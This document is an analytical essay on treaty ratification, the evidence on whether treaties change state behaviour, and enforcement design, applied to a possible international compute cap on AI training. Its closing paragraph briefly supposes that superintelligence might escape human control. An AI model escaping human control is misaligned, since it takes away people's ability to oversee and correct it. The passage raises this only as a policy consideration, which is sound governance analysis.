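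Some bargaining theorists think a difficult Senate helps American negotiators, who can demand concessions by pointing to the votes they need at home. Kelley and Pevehouse argue that this backfires when the Senate often fails to approve treaties, because other governments stop making concessions for a treaty they don't expect to take effect. China would have good reason to worry about this, because if it accepted inspectors to win over the Senate and the Senate then voted no, it would have revealed how much access it was willing to give and received nothing in return.

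### Executive agreements

A president can avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement, which binds the United States under international law just as a treaty does. The president makes a "sole" executive agreement on his own authority, while a "congressional-executive" agreement needs a majority in both houses and is common in trade. A sole executive agreement can take effect on signature, whereas Kelley and Pevehouse found that presidents took an average of 1.8 years to submit a treaty and the Senate took another two years to approve it.

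However, Nyarko's survival analysis in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* found that executive agreements don't last as long as treaties. Nyarko's explanation is that Senate approval takes political effort, so a president who seeks it shows a stronger commitment. Martin (2003) had already argued in *The President and International Commitments* that presidents go through the Senate to signal that they intend to comply.

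If Martin is right, some of the difference in durability is a selection effect, because presidents send the Senate the commitments they most want to keep, and those would have lasted longer in any form. Kelley and Pevehouse doubt that presidents choose so freely. Officials usually settle the form when negotiations begin, and which subjects go to the Senate depends a lot on past practice. On that view, the president's intentions explain less of the difference in durability, but differences between the subjects might explain part of it.

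A treaty capping compute would be useless if it took four years to approve and the American lead is a matter of months. A sole executive agreement would be faster, but the next president could abandon it, and China would know that when deciding what to give up. The president would probably also need Congress to pass a new law to stop private companies from training large models. One compromise is to begin with an executive agreement and submit a treaty on the same terms while that agreement is in force.

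Signing a treaty can also create an obligation for the United States before the Senate has voted, since a signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Bradley (2007), in *Unratified Treaties, Domestic Politics, and the U.S. Constitution*, points out that this is in tension with attempts to limit presidential power. A senator who opposed a cap could therefore object to the signature itself.

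### The European Union and China

The Council, in which national governments sit, decides whether the EU ratifies a treaty, and in many cases it first needs the European Parliament's consent. Parliament consented to the Council of Europe's AI convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Despite that headline, the EU had already signed in 2024, and the vote cleared the way for ratification. The process took 20 months from signature.

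In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress formally decides whether to ratify important treaties. It is unlikely to defy the Communist Party's leadership, so the real decision comes earlier, in the bargaining among ministries and the military that Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe. Formal ratification is therefore easy in China, yet it has left the test-ban treaty unratified for three decades. When China delays, its leaders have probably chosen to wait, perhaps for the United States.

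### The Council of Europe convention on AI

The first binding treaty on AI is now going through this process. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The treaty requires parties to ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). They must take measures on matters such as transparency and accountability, set up or name an independent domestic body to oversee compliance, and, within two years of joining, report on what they have done. The convention creates no international inspectorate. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and any party can leave with a little over three months' notice.

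Governments can meet many of these duties with existing laws, because the convention requires them to "adopt or maintain" measures. The Council of Europe (2024) states in its explanatory report that the convention is not meant to create new human rights obligations.

The rules for companies are looser still. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to firms working on their behalf. For all other private actors, each government must either apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. It must declare its choice but can change the declaration at any time. The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists three declarations. Norway and the EU chose to apply the obligations to private companies, and Ukraine chose other measures.

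A draft Council decision that EU Monitor published provides for the EU to implement the convention "exclusively" through its AI Act and other EU law. Ratification therefore required little further change from the EU, as one would expect of a sincere ratifier.

Several exemptions remove most of what a frontier AI agreement would need to cover:

- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
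- Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, whether a state agency or a private contractor carries them out. These activities must still respect international law. Ordinary police work stays covered unless national security is at stake.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

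Under the research exemption, the convention would not apply to a company training a model of any size, as long as the company had not made the model available and its tests posed no such threat. The convention also contains no duty specific to general-purpose AI. Its definition of an AI system covers both a frontier model and a program that sorts job applications.

Most signatories' own laws don't fill this gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules in places that host no frontier developer, including Britain, Canada, Israel, Japan and Switzerland, which have all signed the convention. Outside the EU, it found no jurisdiction that legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Ratifying the convention would not oblige any of these governments to introduce such a requirement.

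Even this undemanding treaty has moved slowly. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed in June, and the Dutch database still listed 21 on 23 October 2026. The only ratification it listed was the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) had announced on 15 May.

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because the same article lists it separately from member states. That leaves four more, at least three of them from member states. No EU country has signed individually. Unless one does, the three must come from the fifteen other member states that have signed, which range from Britain and Ukraine to San Marino.

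The convention did not enter into force in 2025, although some websites say it did. Three months must pass after the fifth ratification, and the convention then takes effect on the first day of the following month. Even if four states had ratified on 24 October 2026, it could not enter into force before 1 February 2027.

To estimate how fast signatories are ratifying, we can add up the time each has spent since signing, and stop the clock for the EU on the day it ratified. This gives 12,579 days, or 34.4 signatory-years, for one ratification:

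1 / 34.4 ≈ 0.029 per signatory per year

At that rate, four more ratifications from the remaining twenty signatories would take about seven and a half years. But this estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single ratification. The 95% confidence interval runs from one ratification per 6 signatory-years to one per 1,400 or so, which means a wait of between 16 months and three centuries. The calculation also treats each signatory's decision as independent. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein adopt much of the EU's market law and may have been waiting for the EU to go first, in which case several ratifications could come together.

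The ten signatories that joined on the opening day allow a slightly better comparison, because each had more than two years to ratify. One did. If each had a 50% chance of ratifying in that time, roughly the rate for investment treaties, one or fewer would ratify only about 1% of the time. The convention seems slower than a typical investment treaty, although a low count would be less surprising if signatories wait for one another. It is not slow compared with American multilateral treaties, which take nearly four years on average even when they succeed.

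The United States signed the convention on the day it opened for signature, under President Biden, who left office four months later. His successor has shown little interest in binding rules for American developers, so the treaty will most likely never reach the Senate. China has not signed and currently cannot, because only Council of Europe members, the EU and the eleven other states that took part in the negotiations may do so. Other states must wait until the convention is in force and then be invited with every party's approval. Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino, which have fewer than 600,000 people between them, could bring the convention into force without any country that trains the most capable models.

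## Whether joining a treaty changes what states do

The EU's first report under the Council of Europe's AI convention will probably describe high compliance, because the AI Act was already law when the EU signed. The report therefore will not show whether the convention changed anything. Nearly every treaty raises this problem, and political scientists have disagreed for more than twenty years about how to solve it.

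### A treaty that changes nobody

Suppose 100 states can join a treaty that requires them to refrain from some activity. Forty of them would refrain anyway, because they can't afford the activity or don't want it, and the other 60 would not. Thirty-six of the 40 ratify, and 12 of the 60 do too, perhaps for good publicity. No state changes its conduct afterwards.

| | Hold back | Do not hold back | Compliance |
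|---|---|---|---|
| 48 members | 36 | 12 | 75% |
| 52 non-members | 4 | 48 | 8% |

Members' compliance rate is 67 percentage points higher than that of non-members, but the whole gap is a selection effect. More data would not remove it, because a thousand states in the same proportions would produce the same gap and make it look more certain.

Comparing each state with its own past would give the right answer here, but only because no state's willingness changes. In practice, governments often join a treaty just as they lose interest in what it forbids. Their conduct then improves around the date of joining, so the comparison overstates the treaty's effect.

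### Estimating what members would have done otherwise

Matching pairs each member with a non-member that resembles it on everything the researcher has measured, such as income, alliances and past conduct. In the example, a researcher who knew which 40 states were willing would compare willing members with willing non-members, find that all hold back, and correctly conclude that the treaty had no effect.

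But nobody can observe willingness directly. Suppose the researcher knows only which states have an independent regulator. Of the 40 willing states, 30 have one, as do 15 of the other 60. Among equally willing states, those with a regulator are just as likely to join as those without. Matching on regulators then reduces the apparent effect from 67 points to 61. Having a regulator is a fairly good indicator of willingness, yet matching on it removes less than a tenth of the error. Matching works only if the researcher has measured everything important that affects both joining and conduct.

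This assumption can fail even in good conditions. *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science* (Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues, 2018) shows this with an experiment on 30,000 voters in New Haven. The experimenters, Gerber and Green, found that telephone calls did not raise turnout. The political scientist Imai reanalysed the data with matching and concluded that calls raised turnout by five points. Gerber and Green then used his method to compare two groups that nobody had called, one that had been on the list for a call and one that had not. Being on the list could not have affected turnout, but his method still produced a difference of 5.6 points.

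Instrumental variables are another approach. An instrument is something that makes a state more likely to join but affects its conduct in no other way. Suppose the leaders of 50 of the 100 states can ratify without their legislature. Thirty of these states join, compared with 18 of the rest, and each half contains 20 states that hold back. The estimated effect is:

difference in compliance / difference in membership = (40% − 40%) / (60% − 36%) = 0

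This is correct only if the rules for ratification have no other connection with conduct. For example, leaders who can ratify alone may also face weak courts, which could affect whether they show restraint.

Eslava, Esteves and Rohner (2025), in *Peace Rules!*, apply this approach to data from 1850 to 2014. They use worldwide surges in treaty-making, which affect some countries more than others, as their instrument and find that these surges protect small countries from wars with greater powers. The finding is credible only if whatever caused a surge, such as better relations among the great powers, did not also protect the same small countries directly.

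A selection model has one equation for joining a treaty and another for conduct, and allows the unmeasured influences on each to be correlated. If a state joins although its measured traits made this unlikely, researchers using the model infer that something unmeasured, such as a determined government, pushed it to join. If such states also behave better than their traits predict, researchers attribute part of their good conduct to the hidden influence and less to the treaty. They must assume a statistical distribution for the hidden influences, usually a bell-shaped one, and normally also need a variable that affects joining but not conduct.

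Braumoeller and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data that contained a hidden influence. Ordinary regression misestimated the effect by 32% to 121%, and matching by 41% to 145%. A standard selection model was off by at most 14%, and a version with looser assumptions by at most 7%. The test favours selection models because the data contained the problem they were built to handle. The results are still a good reason to distrust matching when governments hide their intentions.

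### The dispute over Article VIII

The best-known argument over these methods concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, which obliges states that accept it to let people obtain foreign currency for ordinary international payments, such as bills for imports. A country can belong to the IMF for decades without accepting the article, but acceptance is permanent. The IMF offers no direct reward for accepting and rarely punishes violations, so researchers can study a legal commitment with few other incentives attached.

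In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) studied 133 countries, with an average of about 20 years of data for each. After allowing for economic conditions, she estimated that a country had an 87% chance of restricting payments in a given year if it had not accepted Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement, compared with 69% if it had. The difference peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country's last restrictions and had almost disappeared after six. Simmons argues that governments stake their reputation with investors when they accept the article, and comply to protect that reputation. She did not correct for how countries came to accept it, partly because she saw no obvious instrumental variable.

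*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) reanalysed the same data and corrected the earlier finding. Starting about four years before countries accepted the article, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. In those years, once von Stein allowed for economic conditions, future members were already behaving like members. IMF officials usually press a country to remove its restrictions and encourage it to accept the article only once it has largely done so. Comparing countries that have accepted with those that have not therefore means comparing countries that the IMF considers ready with many that it does not.

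Von Stein's selection model indicated that unobserved factors that led countries to accept the article also made them less likely to restrict payments. After she corrected for this, acceptance reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in a country's first year without them and by almost nothing later. She concluded that selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the effect that a standard model would report. In her view, the article works mainly by screening out governments that don't intend to comply, because qualifying takes enough effort to deter them. Investors can therefore learn something useful from a country's acceptance, even if the legal promise does little to restrain its government.

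Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract mostly willing governments and still constrain them. A willing government may be tempted to break its promise in a crisis but keep it because it made it formally by joining. They added that good conduct before joining may be an effect of the treaty, if governments reform in order to join. Von Stein had anticipated this argument, noting that countries behaved best in the year they signed and somewhat worse afterwards, which is hard to explain if they were trying to build a reputation.

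Simmons and Hopkins's statistical objections are stronger. Von Stein's model included a variable that equals one only for countries that have already signed, which made her estimates unreliable no matter how much data she had. She also changed several features of Simmons's model at once. When Simmons and Hopkins removed only the correction for selection and kept her other choices, the estimate for a country one year after its last restriction rose from 12.9 to 16.4 points. Most of the gap between the two studies came from those other choices, mainly how each model handled the time since a country's last restrictions.

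Simmons and Hopkins then tried matching 66 countries that had accepted the article with similar six-year periods in which a country had not. Most of the 1,634 candidate periods were poor comparisons, because their average estimated chance of acceptance was 2%, compared with 43% for the countries that did accept. Between 42 and 47 of the 66 were matched to a case with the same number of years of restrictions over the previous four. Simmons and Hopkins used openness to foreign capital and membership of GATT, the main trade agreement of the time, as signs of political will. They estimated that acceptance reduced the chance of restrictions by 24.2 percentage points in the year after signing. The 95% confidence interval, 3.9 to 43.1, includes von Stein's figure of 13.

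Braumoeller and colleagues returned to the same data with their looser selection model and found a smaller effect that lasted longer.

| Study | Method | Reduction in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons | Regression | 18 points in a typical case, 27 at the peak, near zero after six years |
| von Stein | Selection model | 13 points in the first year without restrictions, then near zero |
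| Simmons and Hopkins | Matching | 24 points in the year after signing |
| Braumoeller and colleagues | Looser selection model | 6 points on average for countries that accepted, lasting about a decade |

The newest estimate has a weakness too, because it relies on the assumption that commitments by a country's neighbours affect its restrictions only by making it more likely to accept the article. Simmons had found that countries imposed more restrictions when their neighbours did, so neighbours may also influence restrictions directly.

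The commitment probably had some effect, most likely on governments that were already moving toward compliance. In von Stein's data, countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26% of years, compared with 76% for countries that had not. Estimates attribute at most about half of this 50-point gap to the commitment.

### Human rights and the International Criminal Court

In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), Hathaway compared 166 countries over nearly forty years on torture, fair trials, civil liberties and other subjects. Treaty members generally had better records than non-members. After she controlled for other influences, however, membership was often associated with a worse record than expected. She suggested that joining lets a government express support for human rights while giving up little, which can relieve the pressure for real change.

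Hill (2010), in *Estimating the Effects of Human Rights Treaties on State Behavior*, used matching to compare treaty members with similar non-members. Members of the UN women's convention did better, while members of the Convention against Torture and of the covenant on civil and political rights did worse. This does not establish that the torture convention causes torture. Vreeland had found that dictatorships with more than one party both torture more and are more likely to join, and matching removes such a difference only if the researcher has measured it well.

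Simmons's *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, which relied partly on instrumental variables, suggests that averages across all countries hide the main effect of ratification. Simmons found the clearest improvements in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships, where campaigners and courts had some room to act. In those countries, ratifying the torture convention was associated with less torture. Stable democracies have little to change, and in stable dictatorships nobody can use the treaty against the government.

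Much of this research relies on scores based on annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department. Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that the people who write these reports now look harder for abuse, look in more places and count more acts as abuse. A government that tortures less than it did in 1980 may therefore get the same score. Fariss built a statistical model that allows for these changing standards, using records of events such as mass killings as a steadier reference. The corrected scores show that human rights improved and that members of the torture convention had better records than non-members. This reverses the earlier pattern but does not solve the selection problem, since better-behaved governments may have been more likely to join.

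Treaty commitments are better tested when governments are under pressure to break them. From 2002 the United States asked other governments to promise never to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court, and threatened to cut military aid to many of the court's members if they refused. Kelley's *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* (2007) examined how governments responded. Many members refused anyway. Those that had favoured a strong court from the start were more likely to refuse, as we would expect from selection. But members with a strong rule of law at home also tended to refuse, and Kelley takes this as evidence that some governments value keeping a commitment for its own sake.

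The members of an AI agreement would face a similar test if a powerful state outside it offered them chips or investment to ignore its terms. Their response would be better evidence of whether the agreement changes what they do than several years without such an offer.

### The effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Researchers have also tried to measure whether the NPT reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu listed 13 earlier statistical studies. Six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to improve on these studies. They estimated how likely each country was to have ratified by a given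 year, then compared members with non-members that were about equally likely to have done so. In the matched data, the chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

If the treaty caused all of that difference, it cut the pursuit of nuclear weapons by more than 80%. It is hard to tell whether it did, because a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it. The data also don't distinguish among members that joined because they had never wanted nuclear weapons, members that gave way to outside pressure, as Japan did, and members whose later leaders regretted joining.

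Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden difference between members and non-members would have to be quite large to reverse their result. This is somewhat reassuring, but the desire for a bomb could well be a large difference. The number of cases is also small, and many of the programmes were secret, so new evidence about one or two countries can change the findings. CSIS considers their estimate the most credible statistical one so far, but suggests that the data may never settle the question. The treaty probably did reduce proliferation, since O'Mahoney's documents show suppliers using it to press reluctant states, but it is much less certain that the reduction was sixfold.

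Some of the other evidence people cite is weaker. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that only North Korea has withdrawn, and that no country has built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. But a treaty joined only by states that never wanted nuclear weapons would have an even better record without changing what any of them did.

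### Pooling 224 studies

In 2022 a team including Mathieu Poirier and Steven Hoffman published the first review to combine the statistical evidence on treaties in every field. The team found 224 studies of treaties among more than two countries and pooled results from 82 of the better ones. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security had no measurable effect on average. Poirier and Hoffman summarise the results for governments in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*.

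Surprisingly, membership of GATT was associated with less child labour, while membership of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more. Poirier replied "Not really" when Nautilus asked him the title question of its article *Do International Treaties Work?*

The evidence supports a weaker answer than his, partly because of how the team combined the studies. A study of torture and a study of trade measure different things, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is normally an estimate divided by its standard error:

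z = b / SE

This puts every study on one scale, but the scale mixes the size of an effect with how precisely the study measured it. Suppose one treaty cuts pollution by 2% with a standard error of 0.5%, giving a z of 4, and another cuts it by 20% with a standard error of 10% because data are scarce, giving a z of 2. The first treaty scores twice as high even though its effect is a tenth as large. Trade treaties may look better partly because governments have counted imports and exports carefully for decades.

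Pooling also carries over the faults of the original studies. If most of them failed to correct for selection, their average will be biased in the same way. A finding of no measurable effect also doesn't show that there was none, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have studied some treaties too little to say whether they had an effect.

This matters most for security, the field closest to a compute cap, because the review includes few studies of security treaties. The review began as a project on health, and its published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists environment, finance, health, human rights, humanitarianism and trade as examples of fields to compare, but does not mention security. The few security studies cover very different weapons, so their average is a poor guide to an agreement on AI.

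For people drafting an AI agreement, the most relevant finding is that enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design feature associated with better results in treaties outside trade and finance. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

This finding also has a selection problem, because governments choose a treaty's terms as well as whether to join it. States that already want to do what a treaty requires may accept penalties because they don't expect to face them, and the treaty would then succeed even without the penalties. Negotiators may instead insist on penalties mainly where they expect cheating, in which case the review would understate what penalties achieve. The finding gives drafters a reason to consider penalties, but it is only weak evidence of how much they would help.

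The result on oversight is also easy to misread, because oversight in human rights treaties usually means a committee that reads governments' own reports, which is very different from inspecting a data centre.

The review also found larger effects around signature than around ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the later legal steps do. Another explanation, suggested by the history of Article VIII, is that governments tend to sign when they are already changing their behavior.

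### The tobacco convention

The same group had earlier examined a single treaty in detail, the World Health Organization's tobacco convention. Adopted in 2003, it has 181 members and commits them to measures such as advertising bans and health warnings. In *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019) asked whether the convention made cigarette consumption fall faster. Almost no countries were outside the treaty to serve as a comparison, so they compared global consumption after 2003 with a projection from earlier trends.

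The main public estimates had been smoothed, which removes the sudden changes the study needed to detect, so the researchers assembled figures from national statistics. These covered 71 countries from 1970 to 2015 and over 95% of the world's cigarette consumption. The researchers then tested whether the yearly change in consumption per adult shifted after 2003. Separately, they used data on each country's economy, politics and tobacco industry to forecast what its consumption would have been without the convention.

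Neither method showed that the convention had sped up the global decline, which had begun around 1985. Counting from the start of negotiations in 1999, or from the year the convention became binding on each country, gave the same result. By the forecasting method, however, yearly consumption was over 1,000 cigarettes per adult below the forecast in high-income and European countries, and over 500 above it in Asia and in low- and middle-income countries.

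One possible reason is that tobacco companies moved their efforts to countries with looser rules, which Hoffman and colleagues mention as a general risk of regulation. AI developers could do the same under an agreement that covered only some countries. If they did, a fall in large training runs among members would overstate the agreement's global effect.

The study is limited by its assumption that earlier trends would have continued. If smoking was about to rise for some other reason, a convention that prevented the rise would appear to have done nothing. Supporters also value benefits that consumption data can miss. According to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, the convention was very important when Uruguay defended its tobacco rules before a tribunal. Hoffman and colleagues accept that advertising bans and warnings reduce smoking where governments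 apply them fully, but their study casts doubt on whether adopting the convention made enough governments do so.

### What to measure before an AI agreement begins

An AI agreement could produce impressive figures in its first years without having changed anything. The table gives some examples.

| Early figure | Why it would not show an effect |
|---|---|
| 98% of members train no model above the cap | Most states have never trained a model that large |
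| Members have stricter AI laws than non-members | States with strict laws find it easier to join, as the EU did |
| No member has withdrawn | A state that gives up nothing has no reason to leave |
| Large training runs fall after the agreement starts | Developers may have rushed to finish runs before the deadline |

High compliance might also mean only that the agreement requires very little. The most useful evidence would be a state or company abandoning a training run it had planned and could afford. Recognising such a case requires knowing the plan, so someone has to record plans before the agreement gives anyone a reason to misstate them.

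For a compute cap, the baseline should cover each major developer's largest training runs, its stock of advanced chips, and how it divides them between training new models and serving customers. It should also include planned data centres and chip orders. Otherwise, a developer that cancelled a project because it ran out of money would appear to have complied with the cap. Researchers would need the same figures for countries that are unlikely to join, both as a comparison and to detect developers moving abroad.

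The records should begin several years before signature. Countries started to change their conduct about four years before they accepted Article VIII, so a baseline that began in the year of signing would have missed most of the change. An AI agreement signed in 2028 would therefore need figures from about 2024 onward. Many of those figures probably exist only in companies' own records, and governments could require companies to preserve them now.

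Definitions need to stay fixed as well. If evaluators adopt harder tests of dangerous capabilities every year, models may appear to become more dangerous under an agreement even when they do not, much as stricter reporting hid improvements in human rights. Keeping some old tests in use and storing the raw results, not just a yearly score, would help.

If the only members were the United States and China and both joined on the same day, researchers could not estimate the treaty's effect statistically, even with very good data, because there would be no similar states to match them with. Researchers could instead publish forecasts of each country's training compute before negotiations begin and compare them with what happened. They could also check whether developers whose planned runs were just above the cap shrank those runs while developers below it carried on as before. The best evidence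 might come from internal documents, as it did for the NPT, but O'Mahoney was writing more than forty years after the decisions he studied.

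## Deep and shallow agreements

Members of the International Whaling Convention complied fully with the quotas its commission set, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On compliance*, mention this case as a reminder that compliance differs from effectiveness, though they think it is often a fair first approximation. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, disagree, arguing that good compliance with undemanding treaties is little evidence of how a demanding one would fare.

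### Why deeper agreements may need stronger enforcement

Their argument has four steps:

1. States generally comply with their treaties, even though few treaties contain serious penalties.
2. Many treaties require little that their members would not have done anyway.
3. The more a treaty requires, the more a state gains by breaking it while the others comply.
4. Deeper treaties therefore need a larger threatened cost to hold them together.

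Downs and colleagues imagine a school district that has cut orchestra rehearsals by three-quarters. At concerts, its orchestra makes about as few mistakes as the one in a rival district that cut nothing. The first orchestra may be playing easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler, so counting mistakes alone can't show that rehearsals are useless. Governments also choose what to attempt. They rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break, so most treaties we can observe are easy for their members to keep.

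They illustrate the third and fourth steps with a model of two states that each charge a 100% tariff. As the treaty's tariff cut gets larger, the reward for cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A 5% cut survives if each violation brings two periods of retaliation. Even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than 37.19%. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, including a discount factor of 0.95, meaning a gain next period is worth 95% of the same gain now.

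The retaliation only has to make the violator lose at least as much as it gained. It doesn't have to be fair or match the harm to the victim. It doesn't have to appear in the treaty either, since a state can retaliate through trade or by breaking the agreement itself. The argument applies only where a party would gain by cheating. Rules for transfers between banks need no penalties, because a bank that ignored them would mostly hurt itself.

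Several of Downs and colleagues' examples of shallow treaties are arms control agreements. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic missiles, in 1972, froze the number of land-based launchers when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. Its successor, SALT II, required some cuts in launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Downs and colleagues also count the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals as shallow, because most of the cuts in emissions came before states ratified it.

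Trade is their best example of depth and enforcement increasing together. Under GATT, a state that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members used sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much lower trade barriers in 1994, they also created the World Trade Organization (WTO), where retaliation goes ahead unless every member objects.

Two nuclear treaties fit the argument badly. The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles, and START in 1991 cut warheads by about 40%. Neither had enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that these cuts look deep only in comparison with a Soviet political system that was disappearing. That is partly convincing, but the Soviet Union still existed when it signed both treaties. The treaties remain good evidence that rivals can accept deep cuts without formal penalties, at least when each side can inspect the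 other and start building again if it finds cheating.

### The correlation between depth and enforcement

*Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) reports a statistical test of the argument on 50 multilateral environmental agreements that were in force and that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, and five were too vague to classify. The other ten named a specific sanction, a sanctioning procedure, fines or enforcement through domestic law. Downs and two colleagues scored each agreement for depth and enforcement, and found a correlation of 0.74 between the two.

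This is a strong correlation, but the depth score measured how much members' behaviour had changed between the creation of the agreement and recent published accounts of its impact, not what the agreement required. If penalties make states comply, agreements with penalties will show more change even when they required no more than the others. The score also counts changes that would have happened anyway, for example because a cleaner technology became cheap.

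Enforcement and results therefore go together in this sample, but the correlation is weaker evidence that states add enforcement because an agreement requires a lot of them. Downs calls the measure crude and the data a small first step.

### The management view

Chayes and Chayes explain treaty breaches differently. They argue that breaches often involve no calculated decision to cheat. The treaty's wording may be ambiguous, the government may lack the money and staff to carry it out, or social and economic change may take time to catch up with the treaty's demands. They propose a general tendency to comply as a useful working assumption, not a measured finding, and they doubt that anyone can measure the overall level of compliance.

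If that is right, threats are mostly a waste of effort, and members should instead clarify the rules, help weaker governments and make everyone's conduct easier to see. According to Downs and colleagues, supporters of this view add that penalties are expensive, invite retaliation and work mainly against poor and weak states. Chayes and Chayes also cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty interesting cases in which keeping an inconvenient commitment was seriously in doubt. But the number could be low because the United States avoided commitments that were likely to become inconvenient.

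Chayes and Chayes also argue that a treaty needs only a level of compliance that is acceptable given the interests it protects. This standard makes sense for pollution, where a few violators do limited damage, but less so for a compute cap if a single illegal run could do irreversible harm.

The two views are hard to test against each other. Supporters of the management view point out that treaty bodies rarely punish anyone, but punishment would also be rare if the threat of it deterred violations. Ambiguous treaty language doesn't settle the matter either, because negotiators may leave a clause vague when they can't agree, and a state that cheats can claim it misread the text.

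More useful evidence would come from what happens after a breach. If the cause was honest ambiguity, members should be willing to clarify the clause and able to do so fairly easily. If the cause was incapacity, money and training should reduce breaches without any threat of punishment. If states cheat for gain, breaches should be most common where cheating brings the largest gains, including among governments that could easily comply. The strongest test would compare equally demanding treaties whose penalties differ for reasons unrelated to how willing their members are to comply.

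Existing cases give partial answers. Members of eleven international fisheries commissions often broke the rules, including rich states that could have afforded to monitor their fleets. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships. Downs and colleagues describe violations of it that neither confusion nor poverty could explain. Two American aircraft carriers were close to 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics limited its response to those it knew about.

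Both sides cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, an international limit on oil discharges had little success, and ships discharged three to thirty times the legal amount. A new agreement then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors could see a missing tank far more easily than a discharge at sea, which supports the management view. Ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day, which supports the enforcement view. Detection and penalties improved at the same time, so it's unclear from this case which mattered more.

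Ambiguity could cause real trouble for a compute cap, for instance over whether several linked training runs count as one. Lack of capacity is a poor excuse for the United States or China, since both can find the large data centres on their own territory. The management view is more persuasive for smaller countries, where a government might not know what a foreign company is running in a rented building.

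### How much delay restraint can survive

Simple algebra connects an agreement's depth with the time it takes to discover cheating. Suppose two states agree to restrain themselves, and each gains v per period while both do so, compared with an unrestrained race. A state that cheats gains an extra g per period. The other side notices after L periods and ends the cooperation for good, and both then gain nothing. The discount factor is δ.

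A state that complies forever gets:

v + vδ + vδ² + … = v / (1 − δ)

A state that cheats gets v + g for L periods and then zero:

(v + g)(1 − δ^L) / (1 − δ)

Complying is at least as good as cheating if v ≥ (v + g)(1 − δ^L), which simplifies to:

vδ^L ≥ g(1 − δ^L)

The left side is the future benefits a cheater loses once the other party finds out, and the right side is what the cheater gains before then. Suppose v = 1, δ = 0.9 and g = 2. With a lag of three periods, the left side is 0.73 and the right side is 0.54, so restraint lasts. With a lag of four, they are 0.66 and 0.69, so a cheater gains more than it loses. If g rises to 4, restraint lasts with a lag of two periods but not three.

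The table gives the longest detection lag under which restraint can last when v = 1. A value of zero means that a side gains by cheating even if the other side notices after one period.

| Extra gain from cheating (g) | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

So far, the only punishment for cheating is the end of the agreement. If the cheater also suffers a penalty p in every period after discovery, v + p replaces v on the left side. With g = 4, δ = 0.9 and a lag of three periods, restraint lasts if p is at least 0.49, or about half of what each state gains from restraint. Faster detection and heavier penalties can therefore partly substitute for each other.

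A deeper agreement usually raises both the value of mutual restraint (v) and the temptation to cheat (g). Only their ratio matters, so if both double, restraint survives the same lag. Downs and colleagues assume that g grows faster, which is plausible for tariffs but less certain for AI. A government that expects superintelligence to escape human control would value mutual restraint highly and see little to gain from building it in secret, while one that expects the winner of the race to dominate the world would see an enormous gain. Convincing leaders of the danger could therefore partly replace inspectors and penalties.

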